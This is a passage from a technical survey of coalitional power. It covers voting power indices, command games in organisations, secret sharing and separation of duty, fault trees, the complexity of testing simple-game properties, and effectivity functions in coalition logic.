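The choice of index depends largely on whether the members' shares should add up to 1 and whether the index should satisfy an axiom called *transfer*. Transfer requires that adding the same sufficient coalitions to two different games changes each agent's power by the same amount in both. For example, adding {B,C} to a game in which A is a dictator gives G2, and adding it to G1 gives the three-person majority game. A's Shapley–Shubik index falls by 1/3 both times, from 1 to 2/3 and from 2/3 to 1/3. A's Banzhaf index falls by 1/4 both times,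 but the rescaled Banzhaf index falls by 2/5 in the first case and by 4/15 in the second. The Banzhaf index therefore loses transfer when it is rescaled to add up to 1. Of these three indices, only the Shapley–Shubik index both satisfies transfer and adds up to 1. Abe proved that transfer among games without a veto player is enough to single out the Shapley–Shubik index, provided that the index is also self-dual, adds up to 1, treats interchangeable agents alike and gives dummies nothing.

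Weber argued for the Shapley–Shubik index on different grounds, treating an index as an agent's beliefs about the coalition it will be asked to join. The other agents are placed at random points on a line from 0 to 1, and agent i joins everyone whose point comes before its own. The chance that i is pivotal is its Shapley–Shubik index if i's point is equally likely to fall anywhere on the line, and its Banzhaf index if i's point is exactly in the middle. Weber objected that adding up the agents' Banzhaf indices combines beliefs that cannot all be true, because the agents cannot all be in the middle.

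The rescaled Banzhaf index can produce strange results, such as a voter gaining power by giving away votes. Suppose three large voters have 40, 30 and 20 votes, many tiny voters share another 10, and a motion needs 55. The second and third large voters have exactly 55 votes when joined by half of the tiny votes, so the tiny voters often decide the outcome. As the number of tiny voters grows, their combined share of the index approaches 1 and that of the large voters approaches 0. But if the largest voter gives a small part of its votes to the tiny voters, each large voter's index jumps to about 1/3.

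Rescaling causes the jump. Without it, Weber's formulas give the largest voter about 1/2 with slightly fewer than 40 votes, 5/8 with exactly 40 and 3/4 with slightly more, so the index rises with the voter's weight. Reading the Banzhaf index as a probability, rather than as a share of a fixed total, avoids the problem.

Another objection to both indices is that real agents do not form coalitions in random order or by coin toss. Pitz and Ferraz (2026), in *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices*, weight each coalition by how likely its members are to work together. Suppose B and C refuse to work as a pair, so that {B,C} gets a weight of 0 and every other coalition a weight of 1. Pitz and Ferraz's version of the Banzhaf index then no longer gives the two games the same scores. A still scores 3/4 in both, but B and C each rise to 1/3 in G1 and drop to 0 in G2, where each could change the outcome only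 by joining the other.

Such weights require evidence about which members are likely to ally. Shapley and Shubik deliberately left out such evidence because they wanted to compare rules before anyone knew which alliances would form. In *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, Basteck and Lojkine (2026) instead start from particular preferences and ask which outcomes an agent could bring about by changing its own report while everyone else's stays fixed. In a yes-or-no vote, an agent has power in this sense if it could produce either result. The two classical indices give the probability that an agent has this power, so they describe a rule in general, whereas Basteck and Lojkine's measure can describe one actual vote.

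With the minimal coalitions {A}, {B,C}, {B,D} and {B,E}, the Deegan–Packel index gives A 1/4 and B 3/8, although A can act alone and B cannot. The index also needs monotonicity, so *Voting Power* (2012) restricts it to monotonic rules. If the bank locks the account whenever A and B are logged in together, the minimal coalitions are still those of G2, so the Deegan–Packel formula gives the same numbers despite the lock.

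The Banzhaf formula does reflect the lock, because it can count harm as −1. Adding B makes {C} sufficient but makes {A} and {A,C} insufficient, so B's index is −1/4. A and C each have an index of 1/4. But help and harm can cancel out in a game that is not monotone, so an index of 0 no longer shows that an agent makes no difference.

### Command games

*Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, by the political scientist William Riker, notes that Shapley and Shubik's definition covers only power that comes from the right to vote, where voting alone determines the outcome. Inside a firm or an army, people also give orders. Shapley later modelled this by giving each member a separate simple game, which specifies which groups can decide what that member does. *On authority distributions in organizations* (Hu and Shapley, 2003) develops these *command games*.

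A *boss set* for a member k is a coalition of others that k must obey. An *approval set* is a coalition of others whose consent allows k to act but who cannot compel k to do so. A coalition without k is sufficient in k's command game if it is a boss set. A coalition that includes k is sufficient if its other members form either a boss set or an approval set. Here "can bring about" means that the coalition has the authority to have k act.

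G1 and G2 can both serve as command games for A. In G1, A has no boss sets, and the approval sets are {B}, {C} and {B,C}. Nobody can compel A, but A needs the consent of B or C. In G2, {B,C} is a boss set, and the approval sets are {B}, {C} and the empty coalition. A needs nobody's consent, but B and C can jointly give A orders. The approval sets are exactly the insufficient coalitions that become sufficient when A joins, so A's Banzhaf index in its own command game is the share of the others' coalitions that are approval sets. That share is 3/4 in both games, so the index does not distinguish them, although the lists of boss and approval sets do.

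Authority can also pass through other people. Suppose a director D commands a manager M, who commands a clerk K. D has no direct authority over K.

| Member | Boss sets | Minimal sufficient coalition in the member's command game |
|---|---|---|
| D | none | {D} |
| M | {D}, {D,K} | {D} |
| K | {M}, {D,M} | {M} |

In K's command game, {D} is insufficient, and D is a dummy with a power index of 0. Hu and Shapley add indirect command step by step. They write ω(S) for the set of members whom S can command directly. Here ω({D}) = {D,M}, because D decides freely and M must obey D. D can then use M's authority, and ω({D,M}) = {D,M,K}, so D alone is sufficient to direct K in two steps. M can also direct K, but not M's own actions, because ω({M}) = {K} and adding K brings no further authority.

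The general rule is to start with δ₀(S) = ∅ and repeat

δₜ₊₁(S) = ω(S ∪ δₜ(S))

until the set stops growing. In an organisation with members numbered 0 to 9, Hu and Shapley find that members 0, 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 can command all ten in three steps. The first step covers members 0 to 6. The second adds 7 and 8, who obey 3, and the third adds 9, who obeys 7. The coalitions that can command the whole organisation in this way form a simple game of their own, and it is monotone.

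Now suppose K must obey either D or M, while M must still obey D. In K's command game, D and M are interchangeable, and each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/2. If they disagree, however, D can order M to agree. Hu and Shapley say that a coalition has *complete power* over a member if everyone with a say over that member either belongs to the coalition or is already under its complete power. By this definition, D has complete power over K, but M does not.

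Hu and Shapley also combine all the command games into one distribution of authority. Let P(j,k) be the Shapley–Shubik index of member k in member j's command game. The authority πₖ of each member must then satisfy

πₖ = Σ πⱼ P(j,k),

where the sum runs over all members j, and the authorities add up to 1. Each member, in other words, passes its authority on to those who command it. In the original three-level chain, K passes everything to M, M passes everything to D, and D keeps it, so D ends up with 1 and the others with 0. This identifies who is ultimately in charge, but M gets nothing despite giving K every order. Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026), in *Power and Control in Complex Networks*, make the same distinction when they review measures of corporate control. They ask of each method how well it identifies the ultimate controllers and how well it captures the influence of the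 intermediaries. A shareholder can control a company through a chain of other companies without owning a majority of it.

Command games assume monotonicity, which means that adding members to a boss set always produces another boss set. Hu and Shapley mention a private who takes orders from a sergeant, a captain and a colonel. If the captain and the colonel give opposite orders, the private cannot obey both, so the two together are a boss set only in the sense that they could agree on an order. Indirect command also depends on every link in the chain, so D's authority over K has no effect on a day when M fails to pass the order on.

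## Security systems that require several parties, from 1979

Security engineers try to build systems in which too small a group cannot act, even if its members are willing to break the rules. A rule that two people must approve a payment does not achieve this, because one person with the password can ignore it. The engineers arrived at the same monotone families of coalitions as the voting theorists.

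### Sharing a secret

In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir started from a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to keep documents in a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they need 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. For each of the 462 possible groups of five, there must be a lock that none of the five can open but each of the other six can. Each scientist therefore needs a key for each of the 252 groups of five that can be formed from the other ten.

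Shamir's scheme uses arithmetic instead of locks. Suppose that any two of three agents should be able to recover a secret number, such as a key for signing payments. It takes two points to determine a straight line. The scheme calculates modulo a prime number, here 11, keeping only the remainder after division by 11, so 13 becomes 2. If the secret is 7, a trusted dealer picks a random slope from 0 to 10, say 3, and gives agent x the value 7 + 3x.

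| Agent | 7 + 3x | Share (modulo 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 13 | 2 |
| 3 | 16 | 5 |

Agents 1 and 3 can recover the secret together. Their shares differ by 5 − 10 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11. The line rises by 6 over two steps, so its slope is 3. Going back one step from agent 1's share gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7.

Agent 1 alone learns nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one slope gives agent 1 the share 10. For example, a secret of 0 would need slope 10, and a secret of 4, slope 6. Since the dealer chose the slope at random, all eleven secrets remain equally likely. With ordinary arithmetic, agent 2's share would be 13, which is the secret plus twice the slope, so agent 2 would know that the secret was odd. Real systems use much larger primes, because anyone can guess a number below 11. If k agents must cooperate, the dealer uses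 a random polynomial of degree k − 1, which takes k points to determine.

Cryptographers call a coalition *authorised* if its members can recover the secret from their shares, and the family of all authorised coalitions an *access structure*. Hameed points out in *Simple Games with Applications to Secret Sharing Schemes* that an access structure is a simple game. Monotonicity needs no separate justification here, because an authorised coalition that gains members can ignore their shares and still recover the secret.

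Conversely, every monotone game has a secret-sharing scheme, as Applebaum, Beimel and colleagues (2019) note in *Secret-Sharing Schemes for General and Uniform Access Structures*. Padlocks can implement any such game, with one lock for each maximal insufficient coalition and a key to that lock for everyone outside the coalition. An insufficient coalition lies inside a maximal one, so it cannot open that coalition's lock. A sufficient coalition does not lie inside any insufficient one, so for each lock it has a member with the key. For a digital secret, random numbers that add up to the secret can replace the locks.

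This general method can require very large shares. For over thirty years, the best general schemes for n agents needed shares of roughly 2ⁿ times the secret's length. In 2018 Liu and Vaikuntanathan reduced the exponent from n to 0.994n. Applebaum and colleagues then lowered it to 0.892n, and schemes from 2026 bring it just below 0.5n. It is unclear how much further it can fall. *Secret Sharing at the Shannon Ceiling* (Williamson, 2026) presents games in which the shares must total at least n²/9 + 2n/3 times the secret's length. Williamson built the argument with the AI model ChatGPT 5.6 Sol. In the smallest case, six of the nine agents form two groups of three. Each of the other three agents, called helpers, is assigned a different way of pairing the members of one group with those of the other. A coalition is authorised if it contains a helper and at least one member of each of that helper's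 pairs. The shares must then total at least 15 times the secret's length, whereas Shamir's method for nine agents needs only 9 times. The general lower bound is still far below what the best general schemes use.

Shamir also showed how to give some agents more influence. If signing a cheque requires three shares, and the president holds three, each vice-president two and each other executive one, then the president can sign alone and a vice-president needs one partner. The numbers of shares are the weights of a weighted game.

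Some sensible rules have no such weights. In one of Hameed's examples, a large transfer needs two general managers, four senior tellers, or one manager and three tellers. Exchanging one manager from a sufficient pair for two tellers from a sufficient group of four produces two coalitions, each with one manager and two tellers. Both are insufficient, so by the trading argument no weights exist. The rule still has an efficient scheme. Hameed cites a 1989 result by Ernest Brickell that hierarchical rules of this kind need shares no longer than the secret.

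Secret sharing controls who can recover the key, but not what happens to the key afterwards. In Shamir's cheque example, a signing device collects three shares, briefly rebuilds the company's key, signs and destroys the key. Anyone who can copy the device's memory while it holds the key can sign alone from then on. In the game, that person becomes a sufficient coalition of one, although nobody's share has changed.

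### Separation of duty

In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson argued that business computers should enforce an old accounting practice called *separation of duty*. A firm divides a transaction into parts and requires different people to carry them out. For example, one employee orders goods, another records the delivery and a third authorises payment, so nobody can invent an order and pay for it alone.

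Separation of duty requires that no single person be a sufficient coalition for the outcome "the firm pays for goods it never received". The original payment game fails this test because the administrator can pay alone. The test applies to people rather than accounts, so a game also fails if one employee controls both the assistant and the reviewer.

A firm can also separate duties one transaction at a time. Two clerks may both have permission to prepare vouchers and issue cheques, as long as neither issues a cheque for a voucher they prepared themselves. For any particular voucher, the two clerks can complete both steps together, but neither can do so alone. The values of the game therefore depend on what each clerk has already done as well as on their permissions.

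Separation of duty does not stop two people who collude. Requiring more people raises the number of accomplices a dishonest employee needs, but it also makes it easier for one absent or stubborn employee to block the work. A firm that wants to avoid both problems needs a game in which no single agent is sufficient or blocking. This is impossible with two agents, because if neither can act alone, each can block the other. With three agents, only one of the eight monotone games qualifies, the one in which any two agents are sufficient.

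Shamir recommended the same pattern for larger groups, with 2k − 1 shares, any k of which recover the key. The key can be recovered even if k − 1 shares are lost, and a thief who obtains k − 1 of the remaining shares learns nothing about it. These games are proper and strong.

### Fault trees

Since the early 1960s, safety engineers have studied which combinations of failures are enough to cause an accident. A *fault tree* is a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. An OR gate means any one of the events below it is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must happen. A *cut set* is a set of failures that together cause the accident. If we treat the possible failures as the agents of a simple game, the cut sets are its sufficient coalitions and the *minimal cut sets* are its minimal sufficient coalitions. "Can bring about" then means only that the accident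 follows if those failures occur, and implies no ability or intention.

The same method can turn a description of a company's controls into a list of minimal sufficient coalitions. Suppose the outcome is that the company pays a fake invoice. As before, A is the administrator, B the assistant and C the reviewer. A fourth agent, F, runs a fraud filter that stops fake invoices while it is on. The payment goes through if someone releases the money and someone switches off the filter. A can release the money alone, and so can B and C together. Either F or A can switch off the filter. The full description is

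(A OR (B AND C)) AND (F OR A).

Evaluation starts at the innermost brackets and moves outwards. An OR keeps the coalitions from both sides, and an AND joins every coalition on one side with every coalition on the other.

| Step | Resulting coalitions |
|---|---|
| B AND C | {B,C} |
| A OR (B AND C) | {A}, {B,C} |
| F OR A | {F}, {A} |
| join the last two lists with AND | {A,F}, {A}, {B,C,F}, {A,B,C} |
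| delete any coalition that contains another | {A}, {B,C,F} |

The administrator alone is sufficient, despite the two layers of protection, because A appears in both halves of the formula. *Unconditional Lower Bounds for the Fredman–Khachiyan Algorithms for Monotone Boolean Duality Testing* (Elbassioni, 2026) uses the same rules for formulas that name each agent only once. Those formulas don't need the last step, because no coalition on the list contains another.

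Swapping AND and OR throughout the formula gives the dual game, whose minimal winning coalitions are the minimal blocking coalitions of the original game. Here the new formula is (A AND (B OR C)) OR (F AND A), so the minimal blocking coalitions are {A,B}, {A,C} and {A,F}. The company can therefore be sure of preventing the fraud only if it can rely on A and at least one of B, C and F.

If the administrator needs the reviewer's consent to switch off the filter, the second bracket becomes (F OR (A AND C)). The minimal sufficient coalitions become {A,F}, {A,C} and {B,C,F}, so no one can commit the fraud alone any more. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt, and corrupt agents always work together, the chance of fraud falls from about 1% to about 0.02%. Independence is a strong assumption, because one deceptive email might trick several employees.

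A formula built only from AND and OR is always monotone. If a power cut disabled both the filter and the payment system, adding it to {A} would prevent the payment, so a formula for that case would need a NOT gate.

### How long the descriptions get

With 30 agents there are more than a billion coalitions, so people rarely write out the whole table. The list of minimal sufficient coalitions may be much shorter. If a company has twenty bank accounts, each with its own assistant and reviewer, the only minimal sufficient coalitions are the twenty pairs of assistant and reviewer. But a maximal insufficient coalition contains exactly one of the two agents for every account, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 of those. Freixas, Molinero and colleagues use this family of examples in *The Complexity of Testing Properties of Simple Games* (2008) to prove that converting one list into the other can take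 exponential time.

Formulas can be much shorter than either list. Elbassioni analyses a family of formulas that starts with "x OR y". Each later formula combines four copies of the previous one, with new agents in each copy, as (copy 1 AND copy 2) OR (copy 3 AND copy 4). After three rounds, the formula contains 128 agents, each appearing once, but has 32,768 minimal sufficient coalitions.

Weights are even more compact when they exist, since n agents need only n weights and a quota. Several sets of weights together can describe any monotone game, but Hof and colleagues report that the number of sets required can grow almost as fast as 2ⁿ.

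No method can give every game a short description. Twenty agents can form 184,756 coalitions of ten, none of which contains another. Any selection of these could therefore be the complete list of minimal sufficient coalitions, so there are at least 2^184,756 different games. A method that distinguishes them all needs about 184,756 bits or more for most of them. Short descriptions are possible only when the game has some regular structure, as real organisations often do.

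### Which questions are easy

Computer scientists usually call a question easy if an algorithm can answer it in time at most polynomial in the length of the description, such as the length squared or cubed. In the following table, "hard" means that no such algorithm exists unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

| Question | All sufficient coalitions listed | Minimal ones listed | Weights and quota given |
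|---|---|---|---|
| Is a given coalition sufficient? | easy | easy | easy |
| Is the game proper? | easy | easy | hard |
| Is it strong? | easy | hard | hard |
| Is it both? | easy | in between | hard |
| Does it have weights? | easy | easy | yes, by definition |
| What is an agent's Banzhaf index? | easy | hard | hard |

"Easy" in the first column can be misleading, because the full list may itself be too long to write down.

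A computer can check whether a coalition is sufficient by looking for a minimal coalition inside it, adding up its members' weights, or working through a formula from the inside out. The list of minimal coalitions also makes it easy to test whether a game is proper, which is true exactly when every two minimal coalitions share a member. A list of 1,000 coalitions has only 499,500 pairs to check.

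Strength is harder to test from the same list. The game is strong only if the agents cannot all be divided into two insufficient sides. One such division proves that the game is not strong, but finding it may require a very long search. Freixas and colleagues proved that testing for strength is coNP-complete, which means it is among the hardest questions for which a "no" answer is easy to check.

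Whether a weighted game is proper or strong can depend on whether the agents can be split into two sides of equal weight. In [5; 4, 3, 2, 1], the agents with weights 4 and 1 reach the quota of 5, and so do the agents with weights 3 and 2, so the game is not proper. If the quota is 6, neither side reaches it, so the game is not strong. Finding an equal split is a well-known hard problem, but only when the weights are very large numbers. If there are only a few thousand votes in total, a computer can quickly answer both questions and calculate the Banzhaf index by adding the agents one at a time and counting how many coalitions have each total weight.

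The Banzhaf index is hard to calculate exactly from the minimal list because it can require counting all the sufficient coalitions. For example, if one new agent is added to every minimal coalition, that agent's index is the fraction of all coalitions of the original agents that were sufficient. Estimating an index is much easier, because a computer can choose 10,000 coalitions of the other agents at random and check how often the agent makes a difference, with a standard error of at most half a percentage point. The Deegan–Packel index is easy to calculate exactly, since its formula uses only the minimal list.

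Testing for properness and strength together is probably easier than testing for strength alone. Polyméris and Riquelme (2013) showed in *On the Complexity of the Decisive Problem* that, given the minimal list, an algorithm can do it in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. A game has both properties exactly when it is its own dual, and an algorithm that Michael Fredman and Leonid Khachiyan published in 1996 tests whether two minimal lists are dual. Freixas and colleagues had conjectured that the problem was coNP-complete.

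Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa (2026), in *An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization*, proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can test two lists for duality if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This is the widely used assumption that testing whether certain logical formulas can be satisfied takes exponential time. The AI model GPT-6 Astra found the original proof. The result also applies to testing whether one game is both proper and strong, because any two lists can be combined into a single game by adding new agents y and z. The game's minimal sufficient coalitions are {y,z}, y with each coalition from the first list, and z with each coalition from the second. This game is its own dual, and therefore both proper and strong, exactly when the two lists are dual.

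Elbassioni proved, without assuming the hypothesis, that Fredman and Khachiyan's two algorithms sometimes take a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial. Some other algorithm might still be faster if the hypothesis is false.

Monotonicity can also be hard to test. Freixas and colleagues proved that it is coNP-complete to decide whether a formula that may contain NOT describes a monotone game. A game is not monotone if even one sufficient coalition becomes insufficient when someone joins, but there may be exponentially many coalitions to search. With a full list of sufficient coalitions, monotonicity is easy to test by adding each missing agent to each coalition, one at a time, and checking that the result is also on the list.

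## From votes to strategies, from 1982

If the administrator in the payment game can also freeze the account, whether the assistant and the reviewer succeed depends on what the administrator does. Voting rules avoid this difficulty because they fix in advance which sets of yes votes pass a motion. In other settings, a model of what a group can do has to include the actions open to everyone else.

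### Game forms and effectivity functions

A *game form* specifies a set of agents, the actions available to each, a set of possible outcomes, and a function o that gives the outcome of every combination of actions. It leaves out preferences, since what a group can force does not depend on what its members want.

A coalition can *force* a set of outcomes X if its members can choose actions that lead to an outcome in X whatever everyone else does. An *effectivity function* lists the sets each coalition can force. Hervé Moulin and the game theorist Bezalel Peleg introduced these functions in *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory* (1982) to describe the blocking power of groups in a committee.

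Suppose the administrator can pay or do nothing, the assistant can request the payment or not, and the reviewer can approve it or not. The last two columns of the table add freezing to the administrator's options.

| Coalition | Forces payment | Forces non-payment | Forces payment (with freezing) | Forces non-payment (with freezing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| administrator | yes | no | yes | yes |
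| assistant | no | no | no | no |
| reviewer | no | no | no | no |
| assistant, reviewer | yes | no | no | no |
| administrator, assistant | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| administrator, reviewer | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| all three | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Without freezing, the "payment" column is the original payment game and the "non-payment" column is its dual, so one effectivity function contains both. With freezing, the administrator decides everything alone, and the assistant and the reviewer can no longer force anything.

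Effectivity functions can also describe partial power, between winning and losing. Suppose three committee members fill a job by taking turns to strike one name each from a list of four candidates. One member can keep any one candidate out but cannot choose among the other three. Two members can narrow the choice to any two candidates, and all three can pick the winner. Otten, Borm and colleagues (1995) discuss a class of such veto rules in *Decomposable Effectivity Functions*.

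A simple game is the special case in which power is all or nothing. As Otten and colleagues define it, a winning coalition can force any nonempty set of outcomes, while a losing coalition can force only the set of all outcomes, so it cannot rule anything out. This definition fits a committee that settles every question by the same vote, but not the payment case without freezing, where the administrator can force payment but not non-payment.

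### Two meanings of "can"

In *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (1961), two decades before Moulin and Peleg, Aumann distinguished two ways a coalition might be able to secure a result. His definitions concern the members' payoffs, but they carry over to outcomes. Here s is a joint action of the coalition S, and t is a joint action of everyone outside it.

- S is *α-effective* for X if there is an s such that, for every t, o(s, t) is in X.
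- S is *β-effective* for X if, for every t, there is an s such that o(s, t) is in X.

An α-effective coalition has one plan that works against everything the others might do. A β-effective coalition has a reply that works against each thing the others might do, but may need different replies to different actions. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same time.

| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
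|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows heads | match | mismatch |
| Player 1 shows tails | mismatch | match |

Player 1 is β-effective for a match, because Player 1 can answer heads with heads and tails with tails. But Player 1 is not α-effective for a match, because whichever side Player 1 commits to, Player 2 can choose the other.

A coalition is β-effective for X exactly when it has a successful reply s to every plan t of the agents outside it. Equivalently, those agents have no single plan that prevents X whatever the coalition does. This is weaker than being able to guarantee X, since s can depend on t.

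This difference doesn't matter in voting, because a yes vote never hurts a motion. If a coalition has any reply that passes the motion, voting yes also passes it, so the members don't need to see the other votes first. The same is true of the payment case without freezing. The two notions differ only when the best action depends on what the others do, as it does for a security team that can guard one of two servers and must guess which one an attacker will choose.

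The order of moves can turn one kind of ability into the other. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (Kroupa and Teheux, 2014) describes a game form in which Player 2 sees Player 1's move before replying. A strategy for Player 2 is a rule that gives a reply to each possible move. In matching pennies there are four such rules: always heads, always tails, copy, and do the opposite. "Copy" guarantees a match, so Player 2 is now α-effective for a match. A fraud filter that inspects each request before releasing the money has a similar advantage over one that must fix its response in advance.

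Abilities of the β kind do not always combine. Player 1 is β-effective for a match and Player 2 for a mismatch, but no outcome is both, so a company could not rely on both abilities at once.

If the players can randomise and care only about average payoffs, the gap narrows. Player 1 can secure a 50% chance of a match by tossing the coin, whatever Player 2 does, and Player 2 can keep the chance from rising above 50%. Aumann notes that, by a theorem of von Neumann's, the notions then always coincide in two-player games. They can still differ with three players. In Aumann's example, players 1 and 2 jointly choose a row while player 3 chooses a column, and the entries are the payoffs to players 1 and 2.

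| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

Players 1 and 2 each want an average of at least 0. If they know that player 3 chooses Left with probability q, they can choose Top with probability 1 − q, which gives both of them an average of exactly 0. But no fixed probability of Top guarantees this whatever player 3 does. If player 3 always chooses Left, any chance of Top brings player 2's average below 0, and if player 3 always chooses Right, any chance of Bottom brings player 1's average below 0.

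Aumann suspected that β-effectiveness might be the more important notion, because it determines which payoffs can last when the same players repeat a game endlessly and no group gains by breaking away. But for a single attempt at a task, α-effectiveness is the safer standard, and most later work uses it.

### Coalition logic

*A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (Pauly, 2002) introduced *coalition logic*, a formal language for α-effectivity. The formula [S]φ means that coalition S can guarantee that the statement φ will be true after the next step. Each state of the world has its own game form, whose outcomes are the possible next states.

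Pauly wanted to know which effectivity functions could come from an actual game form. He gave five conditions.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| liveness | No coalition can force the empty set, since something must happen. |
| safety | Every coalition can force the set of all outcomes. |
| outcome monotonicity | A coalition that can force X can force every larger set that contains X. |
| superadditivity | If S can force X and T can force Y, and they have no member in common, together they can force an outcome that lies in both X and Y. |
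| N-maximality | If an outcome in X is possible at all, everyone together can force X. |

Outcome monotonicity concerns weaker goals, not larger coalitions. A coalition that can guarantee payment today can also guarantee payment by Friday.

Coalitions that join forces can often do more than superadditivity guarantees. In *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*, Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini give the example of two people who each choose a Bach or a Stravinsky concert. They can both hear Bach, both hear Stravinsky, or go to different concerts. By choosing Bach, either person can rule out only the outcome in which both hear Stravinsky. If both rule that out, superadditivity guarantees only that they will both hear Bach or go to different concerts, but by choosing together they can ensure that both hear Bach.

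Together, superadditivity and liveness prevent two coalitions with no members in common from forcing incompatible outcomes. In a vote, a winning coalition can force any outcome, so any two winning coalitions must share a member, which means the game must be proper.

The two conditions also imply that cooperation adds nothing only if one person can force every outcome. Suppose that, for each outcome the whole group can force, some member can force it alone. If one member could force x and another could force a different outcome y, then by superadditivity the two together could force an outcome that was both x and y, which is impossible. The same member must therefore be able to force every outcome. *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures* (Pauly 2001) presents this result as a test for dictatorship.

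Pauly's theorem stated that a function satisfies the five conditions exactly when it comes from a game form. Every function that comes from a game form does satisfy them, but Goranko and colleagues found a function with infinitely many outcomes that satisfies them without coming from any game form. It has one agent, and its outcomes are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The agent can force any infinite set of numbers. The empty coalition, which takes no action, counts as forcing any set that leaves out only finitely many numbers.

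In a game form, the empty coalition can force a set only if the set contains every possible outcome. Here it can force the set of all numbers except 7, so 7 is not a possible outcome. The same argument rules out every other number, but some number has to result. Goranko and colleagues repaired the theorem by requiring that if all the agents together can force X, they can also force some particular outcome in X. This condition always holds when there are finitely many outcomes, so Pauly's original theorem is correct for every committee and payment system discussed here.

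### More than one step

Many tasks take several steps. Suppose an assistant can drop an invoice or forward it to a reviewer, who then pays or rejects it. Only one agent acts at each step, but neither controls the whole process. The assistant alone can make sure the invoice is dropped. The reviewer alone can make sure it is either dropped or paid, but not that it is paid.

Pauly calculates such abilities by working backwards. The calculation for whether a coalition can guarantee payment starts with a list containing only the state "paid". It then adds every state from which the coalition can force the next state to be one already on the list, and repeats this until there are no more to add. For the reviewer alone, this adds the state in which the invoice has reached the reviewer, but not the starting state, since the assistant might drop the invoice. For the two agents together, it adds both.

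When a process can loop, Pauly distinguishes two guarantees. A coalition may be able to guarantee that the process ends well, or only that it does not end badly. Two agents who return an invoice to each other forever achieve only the weaker guarantee, because the process never ends.

*Alternating-time temporal logic*, developed by Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman, can express that a coalition has a strategy to make φ true eventually, to keep φ true at every future step, or to keep φ true until something else happens. Later definitions of responsibility also start from such strategies.

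### Why a larger coalition can force at least as much

In the first section, the argument for monotonicity was that an added member could stand aside. With α-effectivity, the added member doesn't need to stand aside, because the original members already have a strategy that works whatever anyone else does.

Suppose that S can force X, so its members have a joint action s that leads to an outcome in X whatever everyone else does. Then any larger coalition T that contains S can also force X. The members of S take action s, the other members of T do anything at all, and the outcome is in X whatever the agents outside T do.

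The same reasoning covers graded results. Kroupa and Teheux let outcomes have scores between 0 and 1 and define a coalition's value as the best score it can guarantee:

value of S = maximum over s of (minimum over t of the score of o(s, t)).

If S can guarantee that the company pays two of its three invoices on time, so can any group T that contains S. β-effectiveness is also monotone, because whatever actions the added members take, S still has a reply to them and to everyone outside T.

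This result does not contradict the earlier case, in which the bank locks the account whenever the administrator and the assistant are both logged in. The table for that case assumed that agents outside a coalition stayed logged out. If the assistant can log in at any time, the administrator alone cannot guarantee payment. The administrator and the assistant together can, because the assistant can agree to stay logged out. Adding the reviewer does not help a coalition guarantee payment, because one of the other two can disrupt a payment by any coalition that does not include them both.

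| Coalition | Earlier table | Can force payment |
|---|---|---|
| administrator | 1 | 0 |
| assistant, reviewer | 1 | 0 |
| administrator, reviewer | 1 | 0 |
| administrator, assistant | 0 | 1 |
| all three | 0 | 1 |

All five entries change, and the new game is monotone. The assistant is as disruptive as before, but its disruption now counts against the coalitions that exclude the assistant.

Some kinds of power do shrink as a coalition grows. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026) describes two robots at a warehouse gate. Robot a can open the gate, close it or leave the decision to robot b. If a fault makes delegation always close the gate, a has the same α-powers as before, because it can still force the gate open or closed, but it can no longer leave both outcomes open.

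Chen and colleagues therefore also record a coalition's *actual powers*, which are the exact sets of outcomes that its actions leave possible. When delegation works, robot *a* has the actual power {open, closed}. The two robots together do not, because their joint action fixes the outcome. Monotonicity therefore holds for what a coalition can guarantee, but not for its actual powers.

### What the proof takes for granted

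The proof requires the set of agents N to stay the same, because it moves an agent who is already in N from outside the coalition to inside it. If a company hires a new agent, N changes, and the new agent may be able to disrupt what the existing agents do. For example, an administrator who could guarantee payment on Monday may be unable to do so on Tuesday, when a new assistant gets a login that can lock the account. The experiments described later, in which larger teams of AI agents do worse, also add new agents to N.

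The standard models also assume that separate agents can always combine their actions. *A minimal coalition logic* (Li and Ju, 2024) drops this assumption, among others. Suppose a room has one chair, and either of two people can sit in it but not both. Li and Ju call an action available if it is possible in at least one case, so each person has an available action that ensures that he or she sits. The two together cannot ensure that both sit, so superadditivity fails.

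Monotonicity still holds. If s is available to S, at least one possible combination of everyone's actions includes s. New members of the group can take their part in that combination, and the result still lies in X. However, they can no longer choose their actions freely, and the guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the first person can ensure sitting only when the second has not taken the chair.

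*Completeness of coalition logics with seriality, independence of agents, or determinism* (2024) mentions that counting attempts as the actions restores free combination. Both people can then try to sit, but neither can guarantee success. The paper also notes that treating nature as a player gives every combination of actions a single result. But α-effectivity then requires a plan to work whatever nature does, so if a power cut is one of nature's moves, nobody can force a payment. The modeller therefore has to decide which failures to leave out of nature's moves.

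#### Cooperation and changing goals

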